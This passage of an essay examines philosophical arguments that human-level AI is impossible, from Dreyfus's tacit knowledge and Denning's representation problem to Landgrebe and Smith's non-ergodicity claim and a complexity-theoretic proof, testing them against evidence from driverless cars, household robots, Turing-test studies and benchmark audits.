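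Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, which takes the bicycle along a curve and pushes it upright again. The required curvature *κ* depends on the angle of lean *θ*, the speed *v* and the strength of gravity *g*:

*κ* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

A cyclist going twice as fast needs only a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not improve their riding.

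### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus was right about the AI of his day. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem, but neither happened by then. Expert systems sold well in the 1980s but failed on cases that any sensible person would find obvious. Rule-based AI never led to anything like general intelligence, and in 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won.

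Dreyfus's claims about machines in general have held up much worse. In his 1965 report, he argued that progress in the less formal kinds of thinking would require an entirely different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Digital computers can now recognize faces and produce usable translations. He also belittled the chess programs of the time, then lost to one in 1967 and protested that he had never said computers couldn't play. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining enormous numbers of positions, without anything like an expert's feel for the board. Even where Dreyfus had described human skill accurately, a machine could reach the same standard by another method.

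Dreyfus (1991) distinguished two research programmes that had competed since the early 1950s. One used computers to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used them to simulate neurons and took learning as its model. He aimed most of his arguments at the symbol programme, and they have little force against a system that nobody wrote rules for. He separately doubted that neural networks would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. How well they generalise is still disputed. Gary Marcus complains that they fail on unfamiliar cases, though such failures don't show that what they lack is a body.

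Fjelland, a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen, tried to defend the argument in the age of neural networks. He accepts that people cannot list all the criteria they use to tell cats from dogs, and that a neural network learns to do it as people do, from examples. Strong Go players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape", yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge. But he thinks they can do so only in an idealised world like a board game's, and that AGI is impossible in principle because computers "are not in the world".

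As evidence that networks learn the wrong things, he cites a program that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. The example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who built the program, deliberately picked photographs that would produce this fault to test whether people would notice it. Networks also pick up such shortcuts by accident, but engineers can often correct them with more varied data.

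Fjelland's other main reason is that computers cannot handle cause and effect because they cannot intervene in the world. He is partly right. A child learns which switch controls the lamp by flipping switches, while a program that only studies records of switches and lamps may mistake a coincidence for a cause. But a robot can flip a switch too, and a software agent can change a line of code and run the program again. Fjelland's objection applies to learning from fixed records, and many machines are no longer limited to that. He could reply that a robot still does not grow up in a culture. He would then have to explain which tasks this prevents it from doing, and AlphaGo's success is a reason not to assume that there are any.

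### Denning's case in *Turing's Mistake*

The most recent book-length version of the argument is *Turing's Mistake* (2026) by Peter Denning, who is known for his work on virtual memory in the 1960s. Denning thinks two of Turing's ideas misled AI research. One is that intelligence can exist without a body, and therefore in software. The other is that a machine can demonstrate intelligence by passing for a human in conversation, which is now called the Turing test. In his view, both ignore tacit knowledge.

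In passages that his publisher quotes in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning names five domains of tacit knowledge that "elude machine learning":

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture, which includes values, norms, moods and relations of power

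He also stresses context, which listeners use to tell whether a remark is sarcastic or sincere. The assumptions behind each conversation come from earlier conversations, and he sees no end to this chain.

The central difficulty is what he calls the representation problem. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Human-level intelligence requires tacit knowledge.
2. A computer can work only with data and instructions that exist in some physical form it can process.
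3. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into such a form. People cannot articulate it, and although it is somehow embodied, nobody knows what to measure in the body to find it.
4. So a computer cannot have human-level intelligence.

Denning's main historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to give computers common sense. Lenat's team entered by hand everyday facts that nobody bothers to write down, such as that people who have died stay dead. After 40 years Cyc contained 25 million entries, but Denning says it still did not give expert systems enough common sense to be experts. He concludes that much of what makes someone an expert cannot be expressed as propositions.

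His example of performance skill is a violinist who can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how to do it. He says a machine can store a description of the skilful result, but nobody knows how to encode the embodied knowledge that produces it. By the same reasoning, he argues that LLMs cannot understand what they write, because they manipulate only words, and words are symbols for meanings that rest on tacit knowledge. He thinks no amount of scaling will give them the embodied knowledge that makes up a culture.

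Denning had been more cautious in a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, written with the philosopher B. Scot Rousse. They reasoned that LLMs can draw inferences only from texts, and that people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and so cannot write about it. They concluded that it "seems unlikely" that LLMs could recover it. The book's publisher goes further, describing this as knowledge that "can never be known by machines".

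### Can a network learn what nobody can write down?

The weak point of Denning's argument is step 3. He infers that nobody can put a skill into a computer because the people who have it can't put it into words, but that doesn't follow. Polanyi's cyclist can't state the rule for staying upright, but a physicist can, and an engineer can build it into a bicycle that balances itself. With neural networks, nobody has to state the rule at all. Engineers supply examples, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its behaviour fits them. The parameters are data in physical form, so step 2 gives no reason to think that they can't hold a skill.

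His claim about texts has a similar flaw. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Few could explain why, and most books never mention the rule, but nearly all follow it. An LLM trained on those books learns the usual order. Tacit knowledge affects what people write, so text can contain evidence of knowledge that its writers could not have described. Text contains much less evidence of how hard a violinist presses the bow, but a camera or a force sensor can record it.

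So Cyc is good evidence against typing in common sense as a list of facts, but it does little to show that a machine can't learn it. The Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, is a more direct test of common sense, designed so that a program could not pass by tricks with grammar. In a typical problem, the city councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the program must work out who "they" are. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer. By 2020 language models got more than 90% of such problems right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan, Marcus and colleagues, accepts that the models beat the test but denies that this shows they have common sense in general. That caution is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than that common sense can't be put into a machine because nobody can articulate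 it.

Some of Polanyi's admirers think neural networks vindicate his ideas. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, published by the Polanyi Society, finds strong similarities between human tacit knowing and the structure of neural networks. Philosophers disagree about whether neural networks have real tacit knowledge. Martin Davies thought that a system has it only if the right kind of internal structure causes its behaviour, and he denied that neural networks qualify. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Céline Budding has argued that LLMs can meet his conditions. Some AI researchers think the field now relies too heavily on tacit knowledge. Subbarao Kambhampati complained in Communications of the ACM that his colleagues discard hard-won explicit knowledge and then make machines relearn it from examples.

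Denning's own position includes something close to this reply. He expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which will be as unreadable to people as human tacit knowledge is to machines. But if a network can hold knowledge that nobody has articulated or can read, then tacit knowledge as such can be physically encoded. Denning could narrow his claim to say that machines cannot have *human* tacit knowledge. That may be true, but step 1 would then have to be that human-level work requires the human kind, and Deep Blue won at chess without a grandmaster's intuition. He also expects networks of agents to become capable enough to cause severe problems while remaining below human general intelligence, so he needs another reason to think they will stay below it.

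Denning has a better case for tasks that involve dealing with people. A therapist or a negotiator has to read human moods, and a machine with a very different sort of tacit knowledge might be bad at this. How bad is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Denning predicts that LLMs won't achieve thought indistinguishable from human thought, which he takes to be the aim of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Five minutes is short, and Denning rejects the test as a measure of intelligence anyway, but the result suggests that LLMs have absorbed much of the unwritten manner of ordinary conversation.

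Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, make a narrower argument that fits the evidence better. Harry Collins, a sociologist, has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. In a 2014 study, these physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper, and their reasons came largely from tacit knowledge they had built up in conversation with other specialists. LLMs learn from written text and aren't present at those conversations. A doctoral student also starts without this knowledge but acquires it by spending several years around the experts. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained on published papers can judge new science as an insider would. It gives less support to the claim that AGI will never be built, because someone could record the conversations, or build a system that joins them and keeps learning from them.

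Denning's objection about feeling is the one part of his case that no training data could overcome. He says that even if a robot could watch skilled musicians and imitate them, it could not grasp how a musician feels when playing or how an audience feels when listening. He may well be right, but he has granted, for the sake of argument, that the robot can play. Unless the feeling makes an audible difference that no robot could imitate, his objection is about consciousness, and a robot without consciousness could still take the violinist's job.

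### What robots show about the need for a body

Dreyfus and Denning both argue that skill depends on having a body, and Denning specifies a biological one. LLMs count against the broadest form of this claim, that all skill requires a body, because they write working programs without one. Robots are a better test of the narrower forms, because they have bodies that are not biological. They matter most for definitions of AGI that include physical work, such as Dettmers's.

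The Dreyfus brothers often used driving as an example of a skill that goes beyond rules. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. Waymo was studying its own cars, and serious injuries are rare enough that the 85% figure is less certain. The cars also kept to areas that Waymo had mapped and prepared for. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safe driving in traffic requires a biological body.

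Waymo's cars still had trouble in unusual situations. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The rule against this is in every American driver's handbook, whereas Dreyfus would have expected a machine to fail where no rule could guide it. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm what they should do. That failure is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind, since human drivers mostly judged the situation for themselves and carried on.

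Household robots are further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a neural network that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. In homes that were not in its training data, the robot put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. After training in about 100 environments, the network did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is some evidence that a robot can acquire, at least for chores such as clearing up a kitchen, part of the general background that Dreyfus thought only a human upbringing could provide.

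Denning and Rousse say in their Communications of the ACM column that people can acquire know-how only through practice, often with a coach. Physical Intelligence's next major system, π*0.6, learned in much the same way in November 2025, by practising while people stepped in to correct its mistakes. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how many tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. These are the company's own results on tasks it chose, and they don't show how the robot would cope with a job it had never practised.

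Results were much less impressive in an independent competition the same year, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation and supplied 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Long chores are hard partly because errors accumulate. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step chore only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

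Some of the shortfall comes from hardware rather than a lack of knowledge. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid made by 1X, in October 2025, a human operator was controlling it remotely. NEO still took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. The operator had a human body, a childhood and a culture, and presumably knew how to load a dishwasher. The robot lacked a good enough hand, a sense of touch and a fast enough connection to the operator.

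It is hard to count clumsy robots as evidence for Dreyfus or Denning, because a robot might fail because its hands are poor, it has had too little practice, or only a living body can support the skill, and all three failures would look much the same. Researchers could distinguish between these causes by improving the hands and the training and seeing whether performance stalls. Physical Intelligence's robots improved with practice in 2025, as one would expect if too little practice had been the problem.

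## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Denning's case is weak because a machine can learn a skill from examples even if nobody can describe it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no number of examples will be enough, because human behaviour has too few stable patterns for a mathematical model to capture. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an admiring but unconvinced review, quotes them as saying that nobody can find a solution "for a priori reasons of mathematics". They therefore think that more data, better hardware and cleverer programmers would make no difference.

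In October 2026 they answered their critics in an essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). Their claim is about what mathematics can describe. They are not hostile to AI, and Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German company whose AI systems handle insurance claims and medical bills. Both men defend a strict form of materialism, so they don't think the mind is a spirit.

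### Five steps to "impossible"

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a living person in natural and social surroundings.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so data about their past may be a poor guide to what they do next.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
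5. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system gains and loses parts, takes in energy from outside and behaves differently in different contexts. A clock is complicated, but they would call it a logic system, because explicit equations capture its behaviour. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists seven properties of complex systems from their book. One is chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Chaos alone does not rule out useful prediction. Several bodies moving under one another's gravity can be chaotic, but as Simon points out, NASA still hit an asteroid 160 metres wide from 7 million miles away. He takes the book's claim to be about systems with all seven properties, which living things generally have.

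The word "adequate" matters even more. By the book's definition, a model is adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose it was built for. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares the best possible emulation of a person to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. A forecast is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow but useless for choosing the hour of a wedding next month. Likewise, whether a partial emulation of a person is good enough to do an accountant's job depends on what accountancy requires, so the fact that it is partial doesn't settle the question.

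It is also unclear how permanent the barrier is. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this makes AGI impossible only in practice and with current techniques, since Landgrebe and Smith have not proved that no other kind of theory could work. They now take a harder line, doubting that human minds could ever create the necessary mathematics, with or without help from algorithms. But they offer no proof of this, so it is a forecast about future mathematicians.

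### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, this means:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* → ∞

The left side is the average over one history for a time *T*, and E[*X*] on the right is the average over all histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, a single molecule visits every part of the bottle equally, so watching it gives the same picture as photographing all the molecules at once.

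For a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor per toss is:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

So the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% per toss. But over a long run, a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per toss is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of roughly 5%. The two averages already differ after two tosses:

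| Tosses | What £100 becomes |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | £225 |
| Heads, tails | £90 |
| Tails, heads | £90 |
| Tails, tails | £36 |
| Average of the four | £110.25 |

Three of the four players have lost money, but the average has gone up because of the one who won twice. After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about £13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52p, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

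The gamble shows that an average over many people can mislead any one of them. It also creates a difficulty for the argument, because this non-ergodic process is easy to model. A program that watched a few thousand tosses could learn the two factors and the odds, work out both averages, and advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. If so, those systems are hard to model because they lack recurrent patterns, and calling them non-ergodic adds little. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that human work has too few such patterns, and much of it, such as preparing tax returns or removing an appendix, has plenty.

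### What a test score guarantees

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning through two quantities, empirical risk and true risk. Take a spam filter *f*. It receives an email *x* and predicts a label, and the correct label is *y*. The loss ℓ is 1 if the filter is wrong and 0 if it is right. Empirical risk is the average loss on *n* emails that the engineers have collected:

*R*ₙ(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

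True risk is the expected loss on an email drawn at random from the distribution *D*, which gives the probability of every kind of email that might turn up:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], where (*x*, *y*) comes from *D*

Engineers can measure a filter's error rate on a sample of emails, but they care about its true error rate on emails drawn from *D*. As long as *D* stays the same, the measured rate is a good guide to the true one. Suppose a finished filter gets 3% of 10,000 fresh, independently drawn emails wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a test of this size misses the true error rate by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand.

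Now suppose that spammers change their methods and a fifth of incoming emails are of a kind that the filter has never met. This is a distribution shift. The filter still gets 3% of the familiar emails wrong, but its error rate *e* on the new ones could be anything from 0 to 1:

overall error = 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × *e*

The result lies between 2.4% and 22.4%, and the old test gives no way to tell where. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee no longer holds. They think this will always be true of any machine that learns from human behaviour, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no sample covers.

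They treat the shift in distribution as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but a process can be non-ergodic without any such shift. Imagine a factory where half the clocks always run fast and half always run slow. Watching one clock for ever would not reveal the average of all the clocks, so the process is non-ergodic. But if the factory never changes, the distribution doesn't either, and a program trained on a large sample of this year's clocks would do as well on next year's. So proving that human life is non-ergodic would not prove that training data must be unrepresentative. The better evidence for that is that fashions, laws and technologies change.

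The filter may still work without the guarantee. The calculation is equally consistent with error rates of 2.4% and 22.4%, and only a test on the new emails can show which is closer. City traffic is a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, and no theorem guarantees that a driverless car will cope with tomorrow's traffic. Yet Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Most people also cope when they start a new job, although nothing guarantees that they will.

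### Two replies from theory

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to universal approximation theorems. George Cybenko published one in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs *K*, and any margin of error *ε*, however small. There is a neural network *g* with a single hidden layer such that:

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < *ε* for every *x* in *K*

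If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, then some neural network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

Landgrebe and Smith have three answers. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. It covers a fixed range of inputs, whereas new ones keep arising in life. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they deny that human behaviour has one.

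The first two answers are correct, and they are enough to show that nobody can derive AGI from the theorem. The third is less convincing. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but a function can take the person's whole history as its input, including what happened on Monday. A machine also doesn't need to reproduce the answer a particular person would have given. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so many functions would be good enough, and training has to find only one.

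The other reply comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, since an ordinary one cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. A brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

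*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/ħ)

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature. A quantum computer could apply this operator to the brain's starting state and calculate what the brain would do next. If the principle holds, nothing in physics prevents a computer from thinking.

Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is an unproven conjecture. More importantly, the calculation needs *H* and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or could measure it. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it still could not predict an open environment.

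Their point about the particles is a strong objection to building AGI by copying a brain atom by atom. Even much simpler copies are difficult. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them but still cannot model the worm's behaviour. However, the same reviewer notes that the brain does much besides thinking, and nobody knows how many of its processes an intelligent machine would have to copy. The machine can't need every particle in exactly the right place, because heat constantly jostles the particles in a living brain without stopping it from thinking.

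The unpredictability of an open environment doesn't rule out AGI, because a real brain can't predict it either. A simulated brain would only have to cope with the world as well as the original to be AGI.

In answering Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith concede that they are not claiming a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They describe the necessary models as unobtainable "in-practice", which differs from the claim in the book's blurb. An argument that a suitable program may exist but nobody can obtain it mainly affects the second factor in the formula for P(built), the chance that AGI is affordable, rather than the first. It supports "never" only if nobody ever finds a way round the obstacle, and a way round might not involve modelling a brain.

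### Does an intelligent machine have to model a person?

Even if nobody ever has an adequate model of a human being, this rules out human-level intelligence in a computer only if such a computer would have to contain one. This premise is easy to miss because the argument uses "model" in two senses. Landgrebe and Smith count any mathematical procedure as a model, including the rules of a chess program, when they say that every algorithm implements one. But when they say that nobody can model a complex system, they mean a faithful description of that particular system. A program could be a model in the first sense, and do a person's job, without being a model of a person.

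Simon makes a similar point with hurricanes. Forecasters cannot say which houses a given hurricane will hit days from now, but a simulation can produce a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. He grants for the sake of argument that no model could predict every choice he will make, but argues that a program could still be an example of human-level intelligence. He compares such a program to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but still made music.

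Another version of the argument is that weather, markets and other people are also complex systems, which a computer might have to model adequately to get by, but can't. Simon replies that people don't master these systems either. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the market. If rules of thumb are enough to cope, a computer might manage without an adequate model of any complex system.

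Landgrebe and Smith reject this reconstruction of their reasoning and hold that people cope because they are not computers. In the 2026 essay they say that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If that is right, at least one physical object, the brain, handles an unpredictable world without an adequate mathematical model of it. They then need to explain what the brain has that no machine could have. Calling it a complex system is not enough, because hurricanes are also complex systems.

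In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith said that human cells and DNA are not essential, which makes the explanation harder to find. They said an entity could evolve to hold convincing conversations if it had real intentions, a way to modify itself (as our ancestors' genes changed over some 3 million years), and enough time and pressure from its environment. They think no computer program could do this, because it would have no intentions. If they are right about that, they still have to show which jobs a machine without intentions could not do.

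Part of Landgrebe and Smith's case still holds as a criticism of present systems. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training, while a person goes on learning. They ask whether a learning system can stay reliable while its surroundings keep changing, which is a good question for experiments. They are confident that it cannot, but the mathematics of risk does not imply this.

### Can a program hold a conversation?

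The 2019 paper names an ability that a machine would need and could not have. Landgrebe and Smith argued that AGI must be able to converse as people do, because a useful machine has to take instructions, read documents or deal with customers. They then gave three reasons why no program could do so:

- Dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model. Many models of processes over time assume that the next step depends only on the present state, which mathematicians call the Markov property. In a conversation, something Mary says in the seventh round may depend on what someone said in the third, and may remind Jack of an experience she knows nothing about.
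- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine.
- People leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a record of their words does not contain it.

When they wrote this in December 2019, the evidence supported them. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of questions correctly on a question-answering test, and said that far larger datasets would not solve the problem.

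The first reason has held up least well. An LLM calculates each new word from the whole conversation so far, up to a limit, so its reply in the seventh round can draw directly on the third. It has no access to Jack's private memory, but Mary doesn't either, and she can still talk to him. The argument also relies on pronoun puzzles to show how much knowledge a listener needs. In one, a salmon catches a smelt "because it was quick", and an otter then catches "it" because "it was slow". These puzzles closely resemble the Winograd problems, on which language models had scored above 90% by 2020.

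Their second reason assumes that each remark is erratic, like the decay of a radioactive atom. No one can predict when a particular atom will decay, but physicists can accurately predict how many atoms in a lump will decay in an hour. Likewise, no one can predict exactly what Jack will say, but a machine that takes his place in the conversation only has to say something sensible.

Turing-test experiments check more directly whether people notice that they are talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and other programs in five-minute conversations, after which participants had to pick the human out of a pair. The 284 participants came from a university's student pool and a paid online panel. If participants could not tell a program from a human, they would pick the program half the time.

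| Program | How often participants chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 did significantly better with this persona than the real people it competed against, but its results were much worse without the persona, so its success depended heavily on style. ELIZA, which mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, won almost a quarter of the time, so some of the judging must have been poor.

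A stricter experiment in early 2025 had the opposite result. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's original instructions more closely and set no time limit, and all but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. GPT-4-Turbo is older and weaker than GPT-4.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the extra time made the difference.

Landgrebe and Smith set stricter conditions. They require spoken conversations of any length, in which the machine sees the other person and does more than react, and the person never has to make the special effort that people make with machines. Neither experiment comes close to meeting these conditions, so their claim about dialogue in general remains untested. But they also expected most people to "rapidly sense" that something was wrong, and most participants who met GPT-4.5 with a persona did not sense this within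 five minutes. They also wrote that the faults of social chatbots would keep "any sane user" from forming a long-term relationship with one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many attached users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

Most work does not require a machine to pass as human. A machine that everyone recognises as a machine can still follow a foreman's instructions or explain a clause in a contract. Landgrebe and Smith made dialogue a necessary condition for AGI because of practical uses like these, which require the machine to understand well enough but not to invent a convincing childhood.

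### The attack on benchmarks

People who think LLMs already refute the argument will probably cite the models' test scores, but Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of those scores are worthless as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from the website GitHub. A model has to fix each problem, and the software project's own tests check whether the fix works. Leading models reached about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

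In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce reference solutions from memory, a strong sign that the test material had been in their training data.

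Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but a test that rejects correct solutions makes it look worse. About 82 problems (0.594 × 138) were faulty, or 16% of the 500. If they all rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score only 84%. So the audit shows that the scores were unreliable, but it gives no simple reason to think that the models' real ability was far lower.

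SWE-bench Pro, whose designers took steps to prevent contamination, gives Landgrebe and Smith stronger support. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on its public part, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Pro's problems are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. GPT-5's score fell to about 15% on private commercial code, which fits Landgrebe and Smith's view. But by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on the public part, although a company's own result on public problems is open to the same suspicion of contamination.

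Similar problems affect other benchmarks. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and asked models to guess it. On the popular MMLU test, GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the questions. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

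They write that it would be a mistake to treat the failure of benchmarks as proof that AGI is impossible. A faulty test doesn't show that what it tests for is absent. They also accept that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination, and that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people review their output carefully.

### A prediction about new tests

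Landgrebe and Smith make one prediction that experiments could check. They say machines will fail tests built from non-ergodic data, provided researchers keep the tests out of training, renew them constantly and prevent developers from optimising for them. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, this prediction is already false. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, and the largest training sets contain about 10¹³ words. Most long questions that people type into a chatbot are therefore sequences that weren't in its training data, and it can usually handle them. The prediction must be about problems of a new kind, but Landgrebe and Smith don't say how different a problem has to be to count as new. Unless they decide this in advance, they could explain any success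 by saying that the problem resembled something in the training data.

They consider the failure of machines on new problems "already obvious" from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. On the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, accuracy collapsed past a certain number of discs. This weakness is real, but it is poor evidence for their argument. The Tower of Hanoi has fixed rules, a known solution and no surprises, so it is clearly a logic system. A short program solves it for any number of discs, and an LLM that can write and run code can use such a program.

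A better test would put a machine in unfamiliar surroundings without instructions and see whether it can work out what to do. ARC-AGI-3 does roughly this with small games, some of which its makers keep private. In the makers' like-for-like tests, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The games are far simpler than a playground or a parliament, so Landgrebe and Smith could object that the games are not complex in the relevant sense. They would then need to name a test that is complex enough and say what score would change their minds.

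## The claimed proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could ever obtain the program AGI would need, but they offer no proof. Iris van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, so a program with human-level intelligence could exist. But they argue that engineers could not find it by training a system on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

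The mathematics appears to be sound, but it is about learning in general. In November 2024, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that nobody had shown that the mathematics applies to human behaviour. His objection defeats the original paper's main claim.

### Easy to check, hard to find

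Suppose a host must choose guests from a list of *n* people under conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla". Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed guest list meets all the conditions. Finding a list that does may take far longer, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists and every known method sometimes takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability, or SAT.

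They usually count a method as practical if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Such a method runs in polynomial time, and a problem is intractable if no method for it does. The difference hardly matters for short lists, but it soon becomes enormous:

| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
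| 30 | 27,000 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

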